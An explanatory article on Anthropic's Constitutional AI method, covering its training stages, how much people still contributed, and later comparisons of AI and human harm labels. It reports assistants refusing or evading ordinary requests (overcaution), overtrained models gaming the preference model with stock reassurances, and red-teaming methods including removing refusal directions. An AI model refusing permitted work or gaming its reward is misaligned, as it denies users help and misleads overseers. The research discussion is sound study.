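# Constitutional AI and the claim that it trains harmlessness with no human harm labels

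## What the paper claimed and how the method works

Constitutional AI is a method for training an AI assistant to avoid harmful answers. In earlier methods, paid workers compared pairs of answers and marked the more harmful one. In Constitutional AI, a language model makes those comparisons using a short list of written principles called a constitution. Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistants, published the method in December 2022.

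Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, reported training a harmless assistant "without any human labels identifying harmful outputs". This is accurate as a description of the training data, because the new models did not learn from any human record of which answer was more harmful. They still depended on people, who wrote the principles, many of the prompts and the worked examples, and made all the labels for helpfulness. The next sentence of the abstract makes the broader claim that the "only human oversight is provided through a list of rules or principles". The broad reading has lasted, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), a paper on the role of human raters in training, says that Constitutional AI has "no annotators". The difference between the two readings comes from the details of the procedure, most of which Anthropic took from an older one.

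### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A language model straight from pretraining has learned to continue text and little else. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives such a model a sentence to complete about who was US president in 2006. It produces George W. Bush, then a jumble of governors, executive orders and plant-breeding treaties. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the main techniques for turning such a model into an assistant. In Lambert's description, developers first train the model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against that reward.

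The unit of data is the preference label, a record of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. People often find it easier to compare two things than to score one on an absolute scale. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) relied on this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where contractors compared one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's behaviour. A second network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward during training.

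Anthropic calls this second network a preference model. It takes a prompt with an answer and outputs one number, the score. The difference between two scores gives the predicted chance that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred) = sigmoid(score(A) − score(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. Christiano and colleagues liken the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win (a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time). Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the labels. When a label simply picks one answer as better, training minimises log(1 + exp(score(worse) − score(better))), the loss given in Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). This loss is close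 to zero when the better answer scores much higher, and it grows steadily as the worse answer's lead increases.

In the final stage, reinforcement learning, the assistant writes answers, the preference model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the assistant towards the kind of answer that scored well. No person has to review the answers at this stage, even in ordinary RLHF, where human labels are used earlier to train the preference model.

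### Evasive answers in the earlier assistant

In April 2022 an overlapping team at Anthropic applied this procedure to two kinds of label at once. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers talked with a model that offered two answers at every turn. Workers on the helpfulness task asked for ordinary assistance and picked the better answer. Workers on the red-teaming task tried to provoke harmful answers, such as help with planning a bank robbery. They picked the *more harmful* answer, and the conversation continued from it.

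The researchers let the workers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the resulting data, sorts the red-team prompts into ten clusters. These include racist language, theft and violence, but also a cluster of irrelevant prompts, such as one asking whether time flows only forward.

Assistants trained on these labels often shut conversations down. One said it was unable to respond when asked for the best career path for a woman. Once a conversation had touched on something objectionable, the assistant could keep giving evasive answers (refusals without a reason) until the end. In the April paper, Bai and colleagues traced this to how they had collected the data. A reply like "I can't answer that" probably earns a very good harmlessness score, and it is easy to learn because the model only has to recognise that a request is harmful.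 Because workers had picked the worse answer each time, the labels showed what to avoid but, beyond the first turn, gave almost no guidance on how to reply well to a harmful request. The team wanted an assistant, nicknamed a "hostage negotiator", that would explain its objection and perhaps talk the person out of the plan.

By December, Bai and colleagues mainly attributed the model's evasiveness to crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive answers. In a footnote, they still listed the rule of picking the more harmful answer as a possible further cause. The two explanations are compatible, because if harm is the only criterion, an empty answer can hardly lose, whether workers mark the more harmful answer or the less harmful one.

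The remedy planned in April was to collect new human labels, with workers choosing the best available response. Constitutional AI made it cheaper to change the criterion, because a researcher could reword a principle and have a model label everything again. Several of the principles appear to have been reworded this way. Under one of them, the model should choose the less harmful answer but avoid answers that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive".

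### The supervised stage: critique and revision

The process starts from a helpful-only model, which Anthropic had trained by RLHF on human helpfulness labels alone. Such a model tends to comply with harmful requests. The researchers gave it red-team prompts, some written by crowdworkers and some by another model, and collected its answers.

In one example from the paper, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The helpful-only model recommends an app called VeryEasyHack (the researchers made the advice up). The researchers then add a fixed instruction to the model's context, asking it to identify ways in which its answer is harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal. The model's critique is that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. With a second instruction, the researchers ask it to rewrite the answer without the harmful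 content. The revised answer strongly advises against the hacking and mentions the legal trouble it could bring. The researchers keep only the question and the revised answer.

Each principle is a pair of instructions, one for the critique and one for the revision. The team wrote 16 principles for this stage, many of them near-duplicates, and drew one at random for each of the four rounds per prompt. The random draw can lead to odd revisions. In a sample about stealing from a grocery store, the model already refuses and suggests food banks in its first revision. In the fourth critique, it objects that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, presumably because the principle drawn was about suitability for children. Bai and colleagues found many of the critiques inaccurate or overstated, though the first revision usually removed most of the harm. The model also sometimes lost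 track of its role and wrote a critique instead of a revision, which the team fixed by adding worked examples to the prompt, known as few-shot examples.

The last step is fine-tuning, or further training on example answers. Bai and colleagues took a pretrained model with no assistant training and fine-tuned it on the revisions that the helpful-only model had written in all four rounds. They mixed in the helpful-only model's answers to ordinary requests so that the result would stay useful. These details come from the body of the paper. In the abstract, they describe fine-tuning "the original model" on the revisions, which suggests that the helpful-only model learned from its own corrections. They called the resulting model SL-CAI, with SL standing for supervised learning.

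Bai and colleagues intended SL-CAI as the starting point for reinforcement learning, not as the finished assistant. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that a model produces, and a model that seldom gives a reasoned refusal would take a long time to produce one by chance. The supervised stage makes such refusals common before reinforcement learning begins.

### The reinforcement stage: comparisons by a model

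The second stage is RLHF with a feedback model comparing the answers in place of a crowdworker. SL-CAI writes two answers to each red-team prompt, and the researchers give the feedback model a multiple-choice question. The question contains the conversation, one principle from a second set of 16, the answers labelled (A) and (B), and the closing words "The answer is:". Under one principle, the model has to judge which answer is less harmful and choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. Other principles are not strictly about harm. Under one of these, the model chooses the most thoughtful, respectful and cordial answer, so the AI harm labels also reflect some preferences about manners.

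A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text, so the researchers take the feedback model's probabilities for "(A)" and "(B)" instead of having it write out an answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logarithms of these probabilities are −0.5 and −1.5. The probabilities are then exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.607 and exp(−1.5) ≈ 0.223, which sum to 0.830 because the model leaves some probability for other continuations. Dividing each by 0.830 gives the label, which weights A as the better answer at about 0.73 and B at about 0.27.

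A label of this kind is "soft", in contrast to a hard label of 1 or 0. With t for the target, here 0.73, the preference model learns by minimising the cross-entropy:

Loss = −t × log P(A preferred) − (1 − t) × log P(B preferred)

With t = 1, this is the ordinary RLHF loss from above. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a later Google study, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained on soft labels with the same kind of loss. The 2017 formula already allowed a split target, which Christiano and colleagues used when a contractor called two clips equally good.

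Soft labels discourage the preference model from scoring one answer too far above the other. In the illustration, the loss is lowest, at about 0.58, when A leads by exactly one point, and it climbs to about 0.86 if the lead grows to three points. With a hard label, the loss would fall from 0.31 to 0.05 over the same stretch and keep falling, so the training would always favour a wider gap. Bai and colleagues got much better results with soft labels. They suspect this is because the feedback model's probabilities are fairly well calibrated, meaning that about 73% of the answers it gives a 73% chance really are the better ones.

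A single preference model then learns from both the AI harm labels and human helpfulness labels, so Lee and colleagues describe the 2022 reward model as a hybrid of human and AI preferences. Because the model gives one score for both qualities, human judgement still shapes the reward, even though no person has compared answers for harm. Reinforcement learning then starts from SL-CAI and produces the finished assistant, RL-CAI. It uses the settings of the April work, including a very small penalty for drifting from the starting model.

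*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, describes the method as replacing the probability that a human prefers one answer with the probability that an AI does. How good the result can be then depends on how closely the AI's probability matches the human's, and on how the AI's biases affect the training that follows.

### Why the reasoned labels were clamped

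The team also tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which the feedback model writes out its reasoning before it chooses. The prompt ends with "Let's think step-by-step", and the researchers read off the probabilities after the model has finished its argument. They used the helpful-only model as the feedback model here because it writes better arguments than a pretrained one.

However, reasoning makes the soft labels less reliable. The written argument typically ends by naming the better option, which pushes that option's probability near 1 even when the two options were close. The probability then reflects the model's stated choice and is a poor measure of how sure it should be. To match a target of 0.99, the preference model must score the preferred response about 4.6 points above the other, compared with one point for a target of 0.73. Bai and colleagues report that assistants trained on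 the raw labels learned to give more extreme responses.

To fix this, the researchers clamped the probabilities, lowering anything above an upper limit to that limit and raising anything below a lower limit to that one. By trial and error, they found that limits of 20% and 80% helped slightly and limits of 40% and 60% helped more, so they used the latter for the main results. A target of 0.6 calls for a lead of only 0.4 points. Since nearly all the raw labels were close to 0 or 1, nearly all the clamped ones must be 0.4 or 0.6, so a flagrant case carries the same weight as a marginal one. Sampling several chains of reasoning for each pair and averaging them would have kept some gradation but required more computation. The researchers did this with five chains when they tested how well models could judge harm, but not when they made the training labels.

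### Which model does what

| Model | Origin | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | RLHF on human helpfulness labels | Writes the first answers, the critiques and the revisions; acts as feedback model in the chain-of-thought version |
| SL-CAI | Pretrained model, fine-tuned on the revisions and on helpful answers | Writes the pairs of answers; starting point for reinforcement learning |
| Feedback model | Usually a pretrained model without further training | Supplies the probabilities behind the harm labels |
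| Preference model | Trained on AI harm labels and human helpfulness labels | Scores answers during reinforcement learning |
| RL-CAI | SL-CAI after reinforcement learning | The finished assistant |

In the supervised stage of Constitutional AI, a model criticises its own answers, but a different model is then trained. In the reinforcement stage, the judge is a separate model from the one being trained. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Constitutional AI* was therefore speaking loosely when it introduced the idea as "What if the AI gives feedback to itself?" Bai and colleagues describe the judge inconsistently. They begin their account of the reinforcement stage by attributing the harm labels to "the language model itself", but a few lines later they call the judge "an independent model", typically a pretrained one. Lambert likewise attributes the data to a "separate LLM".

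Calling the feedback model "independent" slightly overstates its separation from the model being trained, since both come from the same series of pretrained models and may well miss the same problems. In the chain-of-thought version, the feedback model was also trained with RLHF, so human helpfulness labels shaped the model that judges harm.

Lee and colleagues used the term "strict self-improvement" more carefully, keeping it for an experiment on helpfulness in which the judge and the model at the start of training were the same checkpoint (the same saved copy of the network). They did not use it when the judge was only the same size as the model in training, because the two had been fine-tuned differently.

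## What people still supplied

The feedback model compared answers for harm, but people wrote the instructions it followed and started many of the conversations it worked on. The table below counts what people and models each contributed, using figures from Bai and colleagues and a few calculations based on them (for instance, four revisions for each red-team prompt make 731,324 revisions).

| Stage | Material | From people | From models | Human share |
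|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beforehand | Labels behind the helpful-only model | All (helpfulness only) | None | 100% |
| Supervised | Red-team prompts | 42,496 | 140,335 | 23% |
| Supervised | Revised answers to them | 0 | 731,324 | 0% |
| Supervised | Helpfulness prompts | 135,296 | 0 | 100% |
| Supervised | Answers to them | 0 | 270,592 | 0% |
| Supervised | Principles; worked critiques | 16; 5 | 0 | 100% |
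| Reinforcement | Helpfulness labels | 135,296 | 0 | 100% |
| Reinforcement | Harm labels | 0 | 182,831 | 0% |
| Reinforcement | All preference labels | 135,296 | 182,831 | 43% |
| Reinforcement | Red-team prompts | 42,496 | 631,477 | 6% |
| Reinforcement | Helpfulness prompts | 135,296 | 474,300 | 22% |
| Reinforcement | Principles; worked comparisons | 16; 6 | 0 | 100% |

People wrote about 23% of the red-team prompts in the supervised stage. For reinforcement learning, the team added 491,142 model-written prompts, which lowered the human share to 6%. These percentages slightly understate the human contribution, because the researchers generated the first batch of model-written prompts by showing a pretrained model examples that presumably came from crowdworkers.

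The counts are also a poor guide to influence. The researchers drew one of the 16 comparison principles at random for each harm label, so each principle applied to about 11,400 labels on average, while a crowdworker's choice between two answers produced one label. The researchers also used human helpfulness labels twice, to train the helpful-only model, which wrote every critique and revision, and as 43% of the data for the preference model.

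Constitutional AI removed only the human harm labels, replacing them with AI labels. Crowdworkers had made about 44,000 red-team comparisons for the April work, and the feedback model generated roughly four times as many.

### Worked examples with verdicts in them

The few-shot examples are the smallest entry in the table, but they come closest to being human harm labels, because some of them record a person's judgment of which of two answers is less harmful. For the chain-of-thought version, the team wrote six comparisons by hand, each with two answers, some reasoning and a verdict. Three of the verdicts depend on harm. In one of these comparisons, both answers explain how people use date-rape drugs, and the written reasoning is that both are bad but the first at least mentions that this is illegal.

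The verdicts in the examples stay fixed while the principle printed above them changes at random. One example compares two outlines for an essay on the fall of the Roman Empire, and its verdict favors the one with the numbered sections the user asked for. That verdict is the same whether the principle is about racism or good manners. The examples therefore give the feedback model some guidance that the principles do not contain.

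People supplied five worked critiques with revisions for the supervised stage. In one, a user wants to set fire to his boss's car and the assistant has already talked him out of it. The critique is favorable and the revision repeats the answer unchanged, which shows the model that it may leave a good answer alone. Another critique contains a slip, the statement that arson "should be condoned".

### The principles and who chose them

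Anthropic's researchers wrote all 32 principles, and most of them mention harm or ethics without defining either. One reads, in full, "Please choose the response that is the most helpful, honest, and harmless." Another has the feedback model pick the answer that sounds most like a "peaceful, ethical, and wise person", and gives Martin Luther King Jr. and Mahatma Gandhi as examples. In the supervised stage, one pair of instructions has the model rewrite its answer the way a "sensitive friend or therapist" would.

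Bai and colleagues say they chose the principles in "a fairly ad hoc and iterative way" for research purposes, and they contrast this with the more careful design of the rules for Sparrow, a DeepMind assistant. They write that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop the principles in future, and that the principles should vary with the model's use and location. They add that the principles deserve careful study because they consist of so few sentences and contain so little information.

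Anthropic was still using most of the ad hoc list in 2023. Its *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* includes the 58 principles the company was using for Claude that year, and 15 of the 16 comparison principles are among them, lightly edited. One edit replaced the references to Martin Luther King Jr. and Mahatma Gandhi with a "peaceful, ethical, and respectful person."

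For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 US adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, which the organisers used to produce 75 principles. These overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own. Testers found a model trained on the public principles as helpful and as harmless as one trained on Anthropic's. It also showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test.

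According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the AI labels in this kind of arrangement extend the judgement of a representative body instead of the designers'. In this experiment, though, the designers still had a large say. They admitted only people who had recently both read about and discussed generative AI, because others had submitted off-topic statements in the pilots. They also merged similar statements and reworded them to fit the training format.

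Agreement on rules this general may also be shallow. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) cites a 1964 finding by the political scientist Philip Converse that people endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered. It suggests forcing trade-offs to see whether people still endorse the principles. Anthropic's vote did something like this by accident. Participants agreed on most statements, but the two opinion groups disagreed on whether an AI should put the common good or individual liberty first, and the organisers left both statements out.

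### Three wordings against the count

The narrow claim, that no human labels identified harmful outputs, is true of the training data, for which the table lists zero such labels. The three harm verdicts in the worked examples contradict it only if "labels" includes text in the feedback model's prompt, and researchers do not normally use the word that way. People did judge harm when they tested the finished assistants, but those judgments were used for evaluation rather than training.

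The abstract's next sentence limits human oversight to a list of rules or principles. That is plainly too broad a claim for the whole system, which also used 135,296 human labels. Bai and colleagues probably meant harmlessness alone, but even then the sentence omits the prompts and the worked examples. A prompt arguably isn't oversight, because it poses a problem without indicating the right answer, although whoever picks the prompts also decides what the training covers. Omitting the worked examples is harder to justify, and the paper's introduction includes them, describing human supervision as coming from the principles "along with a small number of examples used for few-shot prompting".

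Anthropic later made a stronger claim. Engadget's *Anthropic explains how Claude's AI constitution protects it against adversarial inputs* quotes the company as writing that the model "received no human data on harmlessness" and that its results on harmlessness "came purely from AI supervision". The first claim is false unless "data" means labels. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the prompts to provoke harmful answers, and the team itself called such material the "harmlessness" dataset in the April paper. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the fact that people wrote the principles.

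The body of the December paper is much more careful than either of the broader wordings. Bai and colleagues write that they "still relied on human supervision in the form of helpfulness labels". They explain that they could have mixed human and AI labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, but left out human harm labels to show that the technique works. They expected that a later version could do without human helpfulness labels too, but they had not tried it. They wanted to get more out of people's effort and make its influence easier to inspect, and they write that their ultimate goal was "*not* to remove human supervision entirely".

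*Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* warns that needing fewer people may make it easier for developers to release systthat humans have barely tested or observed, and that automated supervision may obscure how decisions are made. It also describes a benefit, which is that fewer workers would have to spend their days trying to make a model say vile things.

### Harm judgements that carry no label

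Even if the narrow claim is true, human views about harm may have reached the models in other ways, such as through the sorting of prompts. In the April work, crowdworkers used separate interfaces for helpfulness and red-teaming, and the December paper kept this division. The task a worker was doing therefore determined which conversations the feedback model would judge for harm.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the 324 US crowdworkers who did this sorting. They were told to "make the AI behave badly", with no definition of "harmful". About 50 of them produced some 80% of the attacks. Some workers relied on templates, repeatedly asking for a term that starts with a given letter and insults some group. Nobody asked for malicious code, although the models had trained partly on Python. When other workers reviewed 1,000 of the conversations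 to decide whether the attack had succeeded, their agreement was poor to fair (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

The division between red-team and helpfulness prompts was rough in other ways. *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, the audit of the April data, found a red-team prompt asking what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup. It also found that the words "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the red-team part, and "American" and "young" more often in the helpfulness part. If the December prompts share this pattern, the feedback model applied its harm principles disproportionately to conversations that mention Muslims or Jews. The audit also found that small models trained on the April data could become more overcautious about some groups than others. But that training used the human labels, so the experiment cannot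 show the effect of the sorting alone.

Some red-team prompts were shaped by human harm labels. Each prompt is a partial conversation, and workers continued from the more harmful answer, so a prompt taken from a later turn includes an answer that someone chose as worse. The researchers dropped the label but kept the text. This makes the situations nastier than they would otherwise be, but it doesn't show the model which reply is better, so it does not undermine the narrow claim.

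The helpfulness labels matter more, because they do indicate which reply is better. Under the longer instructions for helpfulness raters, which Bai and colleagues reproduce in the April paper, the AI should never condone obviously bad or illegal behaviour, and if a user asks for something highly inappropriate, "it should politely refuse". A message to the regular workers also encouraged them to try "sensitive/bad-seeming tasks" in helpfulness mode. A rater who followed both would sometimes have preferred a refusal to a compliant answer, and that choice would have gone into the data as a helpfulness label.

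Human harm labels also influenced which answers the raters saw. For 52,000 of the roughly 118,000 helpfulness comparisons in the April set, a model typically wrote 16 answers, and a preference model trained partly on harm labels chose which ones to show. Another 22,000 comparisons used assistants trained by RLHF, some of which were also trained on harm data. The December set is somewhat larger and draws on the same collection, so it probably contains many of these comparisons.

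The human helpfulness labels probably taught little about harmlessness. The helpful-only model learned from no human comparisons except these labels, and Bai and colleagues found that it became more harmful as training went on. They attributed this to a growing willingness to help with dangerous requests, such as how to make anthrax. If raters had often rewarded refusals, the model should have become less harmful.

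The researchers' own judgement had a more direct effect. They read what the assistants wrote, found some of it preachy or accusatory, and changed the principles. In the public-input experiment, according to Anthropic, early models answered "hey" by apologising for previous inappropriate and harmful responses, and staff then reduced the weight of the harmlessness data based on human evaluations. In both cases, people's judgements of the outputs changed the training but were not recorded as labels.

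Human judgments about harm enter most broadly through the pretraining text. The principles don't define words like "harmful" and "ethical", so the feedback model has to interpret them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* describes its verdicts as evidence of how people use such words, drawn from the writing it was trained on. The preference model also starts from a pretrained model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) argues that value biases from pretraining persist because pretraining data outweighs preference data by many orders of magnitude. Ordinary RLHF has the same problem, but tens of thousands of human harm labels can counteract the inherited biases. Constitutional AI relies mostly on 16 short principles and a few examples to counteract them, and a model with the same biases has to interpret those principles and examples.

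## What the experiments show about replacing human harm labels

Sixteen short principles can replace human harm labels only if the model applying them judges harm about as well as people do. Bai and colleagues tested this with 438 questions, each a conversation ending in two possible replies, one of which the researchers had already judged better. They had written 221 of the questions for a 2021 paper. Models by then got well over 90% of those right, so the researchers added 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harms.

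One of the judges was a preference model trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The others were language models that answered each question as multiple choice. The preference model still did better at 52 billion parameters, the largest size tested, but the gap narrowed as model size increased. Reasoning before answering helped the larger language models considerably, and averaging over five chains of reasoning helped a little more. Based on this trend, Bai and colleagues expected language models above 52 billion parameters to rival preference models trained on human labels.

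The test probably favours the language models slightly, because some of the new questions treat an evasive reply as the wrong answer, whereas the preference model had learned from crowdworkers who tended to reward evasion. A second test, on 254 red-team conversations, was easier than it looks because it left out the cases people disagree about. The models had to decide whether the assistant had behaved harmfully or ethically, but the researchers kept only conversations that both the crowdworker and a separate reviewer had given the lowest or the highest harm rating.

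Later work supports the expectation about size, at least for narrow questions. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI models of four sizes answer yes-or-no questions about a reply, such as whether it contains judgemental language. Average accuracy rose from 44% for the smallest model to 94% for one about the size of GPT-4. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers had tuned the prompts by hand on the same 518 replies.

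### The crowdworkers' comparisons

The main experiment tested the finished assistants. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations and picked the better of two models' replies at each turn. Bai and colleagues collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 snapshots (copies of the models saved at different points in training). Each snapshot took part in an average of about 680 harmlessness comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, a snapshot's rating against an equal opponent would be accurate to within about 26 Elo points. Comparisons within one conversation are not independent, so the real margin is wider.

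At 52 billion parameters, the helpful-only model was the most harmful, followed by SL-CAI and then by the natural comparison for the new method, an assistant trained by RLHF on human labels for both helpfulness and harm. RL-CAI was significantly more harmless than this assistant. The version with chain-of-thought labels seemed slightly more harmless still, but slightly less helpful. The RL-CAI models were also less harmful at a given level of helpfulness.

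Each of the 8,135 harmlessness comparisons is a human harm label, collected to test the models rather than train them. Two automatic measures in the paper also depend on human harm labels. For one of them, the team scored the revisions from the supervised stage with a preference model trained only on human feedback. The harmlessness score rose with each revision and the helpfulness score fell, although Bai and colleagues caution that high scores from such models are poorly calibrated.

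The other measure was based on ratings from 0 to 4 that red-team workers gave their own success in getting a harmful response. The team trained a model to predict these ratings, then used it to score the assistants on 64 hand-picked prompts kept out of training, with 256 answers to each. Without human labels like these, the team could only have used model judgements to test whether model judgements work.

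### Why the comparison does not isolate the labels

Bai and colleagues write in their summary of the results that AI labels led to performance on harmlessness "equaling or exceeding" that of human feedback. This is true of the assistants they compared, but those assistants differed in more than the source of their labels.

The biggest problem is that the comparison partly measured evasiveness. The researchers told testers that, when two replies were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that was less evasive and explained its objection. The rival assistant had been trained on older labels that rewarded evasion, so testers marked it down for what it had been trained to do. When someone asked how to get rid of homeless people, it answered, "I'm sorry. I won't respond", while RL-CAI discussed housing and treatment for addiction. Neither reply is harmful, but testers following these instructions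 would prefer RL-CAI's.

Late in training, the model trained with human harm labels got worse on one harm measure, harmlessness Elo, but kept improving on the other, the 0-to-4 scale. Bai and colleagues suspect that it was becoming increasingly evasive. That would explain both results, because testers prefer a thoughtful answer to a refusal, but a red-teamer can't count a refusal as a success. The testers also came from a different company, Surge AI, than most of the workers who had made the training labels.

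The models' starting points also differed. RL-CAI began reinforcement learning from SL-CAI, which had already learned to give reasoned refusals, while the comparison model began from a pretrained model. Some of RL-CAI's lead may therefore come from the supervised stage. RL-CAI's training also used roughly four times as many harm labels. But the team used the same training prompts and settings in all the runs, which rules out some other explanations.

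Lee and colleagues noted that the 2022 work "did not directly compare the efficacy of human vs. AI feedback". A cleaner test would train two assistants from the same starting model, one on people's labels and the other on a feedback model's labels, with both sets covering the same pairs of answers and following the same instructions. The original comparison is still useful to a developer who wants an assistant that explains its refusals, because the new procedure produced one. But the developer can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from replacing the human labels.

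### Inaccurate critiques and stock reassurance

The critiques in the supervised stage were often wrong or overstated. Bai and colleagues tested whether they were needed by asking for revisions without them. Small models did worse without critiques, but large models showed no noticeable difference. The team kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. That is a weak reason if the critiques are inaccurate and the revisions are much the same without them.

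Overtraining caused a different problem in the reinforcement stage. A preference model only approximates what people want, so an assistant trained against it for too long can learn phrases that raise its score without improving the answer. Overtrained RL-CAI models became too harsh with people who asked harmful questions, or added the same comforting words, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to their responses to most red-team prompts. In one sample, the user asks whether white people are superior to other races, and the model firmly says no, then assures the user that they are worthy exactly as they are.

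Samples from the chain-of-thought version still show traces of this behaviour. When asked "Can you trust Asians?", it objects to the stereotype, recommends therapy and encourages the user to become "an equal opportunity employer". The researchers tried to reduce such behaviour by rewording principles, using all 16 of them and softening the labels, but they describe the improvements only as qualitative.

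### Later tests of human against AI labels

In 2023, Lee and colleagues at Google ran the missing comparison between human and AI harm labels. They took pairs of answers from Anthropic's April 2022 data and trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model. They then used each reward model to train a copy of the same small starting model. Human evaluators rated 88% of answers from the model trained with AI labels as harmless, against 76% for the one trained with human labels and 64% for the starting model. On summarisation and helpfulness, the two kinds of label performed about equally.

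The AI labels did better than the human ones even though PaLM 2 agreed with the crowdworkers only about 70% of the time on the harmlessness data. Agreement rose from 69.4% to 72.1% when the prompt included two worked examples, while examples gave no benefit on the other tasks. This is modest evidence that the worked examples in Constitutional AI also carry information about harm that a general instruction lacks.

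The 12-point lead is the best evidence that AI harm labels can beat human ones, but the crowdworkers had worked without a definition of "harmful", so the AI labels were compared with fairly weak human labels. The evaluators also rated each answer separately as harmless or harmful, so a model could score well by refusing more often. PaLM 2 Large was also much bigger than the model in training, so some of the gain may come from a more capable judge.

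Mu and colleagues compared AI feedback with more careful human labels. Their annotators had spent months labelling similar prompts, worked from detailed guidelines and rated four answers per prompt from 1 to 7. The alternative was a set of specific rules, such as that a refusal should contain a short apology and no judgemental language. A model checked each answer against the rules, and the result was added to the reward during reinforcement learning. Researchers who did not know which model had written which answer then judged the results:

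| Safety training | Free of disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rules checked by a model | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules have the best F1 score, which gives equal weight to avoiding harm and avoiding needless refusals, but the human labels scored higher on safety alone. The human labels' weakness was needless refusals, a problem Anthropic had also met in April 2022. In OpenAI's first run with human labels, the model refused every safe request in the test set because the data contained too few examples of refusals with low ratings. After the researchers repaired the data, the model still refused about 15% of safe requests. Better-chosen comparisons might have reduced these refusals further without replacing the annotators.

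The rule-based method also used human labels, since researchers labelled 518 answers by hand to tune the model's prompts. When they limited the human-label baseline to the same number of answers, it did slightly worse than the rule-based method on both safety and refusals, so the rules made better use of a small amount of human work. Mu and colleagues also criticise principles like "choose the response that is less harmful" for leaving so much to the model's discretion.

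Developers now also use model judges to evaluate finished systems and to supply rewards based on written rubrics, as Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Other researchers are trying to combine AI and human labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats AI labels as cheap but biased wherever the model's preferences differ from people's, and pairs a large set of them with a smaller human set. Lee and colleagues had tried a simple mixture and found it no better than human labels alone.

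### Stronger judges and smaller models

When the judge is more capable than the model in training, AI feedback can be an indirect way of copying the judge. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, examined a common recipe in which a model first imitates answers from GPT-3.5 and then learns from GPT-4's preferences. The second step often raised the win rate on 805 test instructions by more than ten percentage points. But models trained only to imitate GPT-4's answers did as well or better, and adding GPT-4's feedback to that training brought little or no benefit.

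Sharma and colleagues tested how well models follow instructions, not harmlessness. Their criticism also applies less to Constitutional AI than to the later recipes, because Anthropic took its judge and its assistant from the same series of models. It does apply to attempts to reproduce the method with a judge from a different series.

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, applied Constitutional AI to Llama 3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. Zhang had the model revise its own answers to Anthropic's red-team prompts using Anthropic's principles, then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 of the resulting conversations. GPT-4o then chose between pairs of answers, and Zhang trained the model on the resulting 5,000 comparisons with a simpler method that needs no separate preference model. The share of harmful prompts that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%, while the average score on a conversation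 benchmark dropped by 9.8%.

The finished model also got stuck repeating cheerful sign-offs, such as "Have a great day! :)". Zhang traced this to repeated emojis in the revisions, which the model had learned to imitate, and concluded that self-improvement emerges only in larger models. One run at one size is weak evidence for that, especially since cleaning the data could have removed the fault. The training also wasn't quite self-improvement, because GPT-4o made the preference labels. The experiment shows that the method can make a small model safer, but it included no version trained on human harm labels, so it doesn't show how the two approaches compare.

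Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested only the critique and revision, without further training. They took four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, suppressed their tendency to refuse by removing one direction from their internal activations, and gave them 90 harmful prompts. The two models based on Llama often corrected their answers. Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 frequently failed to identify the harm, and some critiques suggested ways to improve a harmful answer.

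Removing Qwen2.5's refusals made it answer no nearly every time it was asked whether a situation was wrong. Its accuracy on that test fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to chance. It could still identify harmful situations fairly well on multiple-choice questions. A model that writes poor critiques may therefore still be a usable judge in the second stage of Constitutional AI, where it only has to choose between two answers.

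### The "perpetual motion" worry

Even where the method works, it can be hard to see how a model could learn more about ethics from its own output than it already knew. Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten in 2023, called the result "creepy perpetual motion" and compared it to having a model write an ethics textbook and then study from it.

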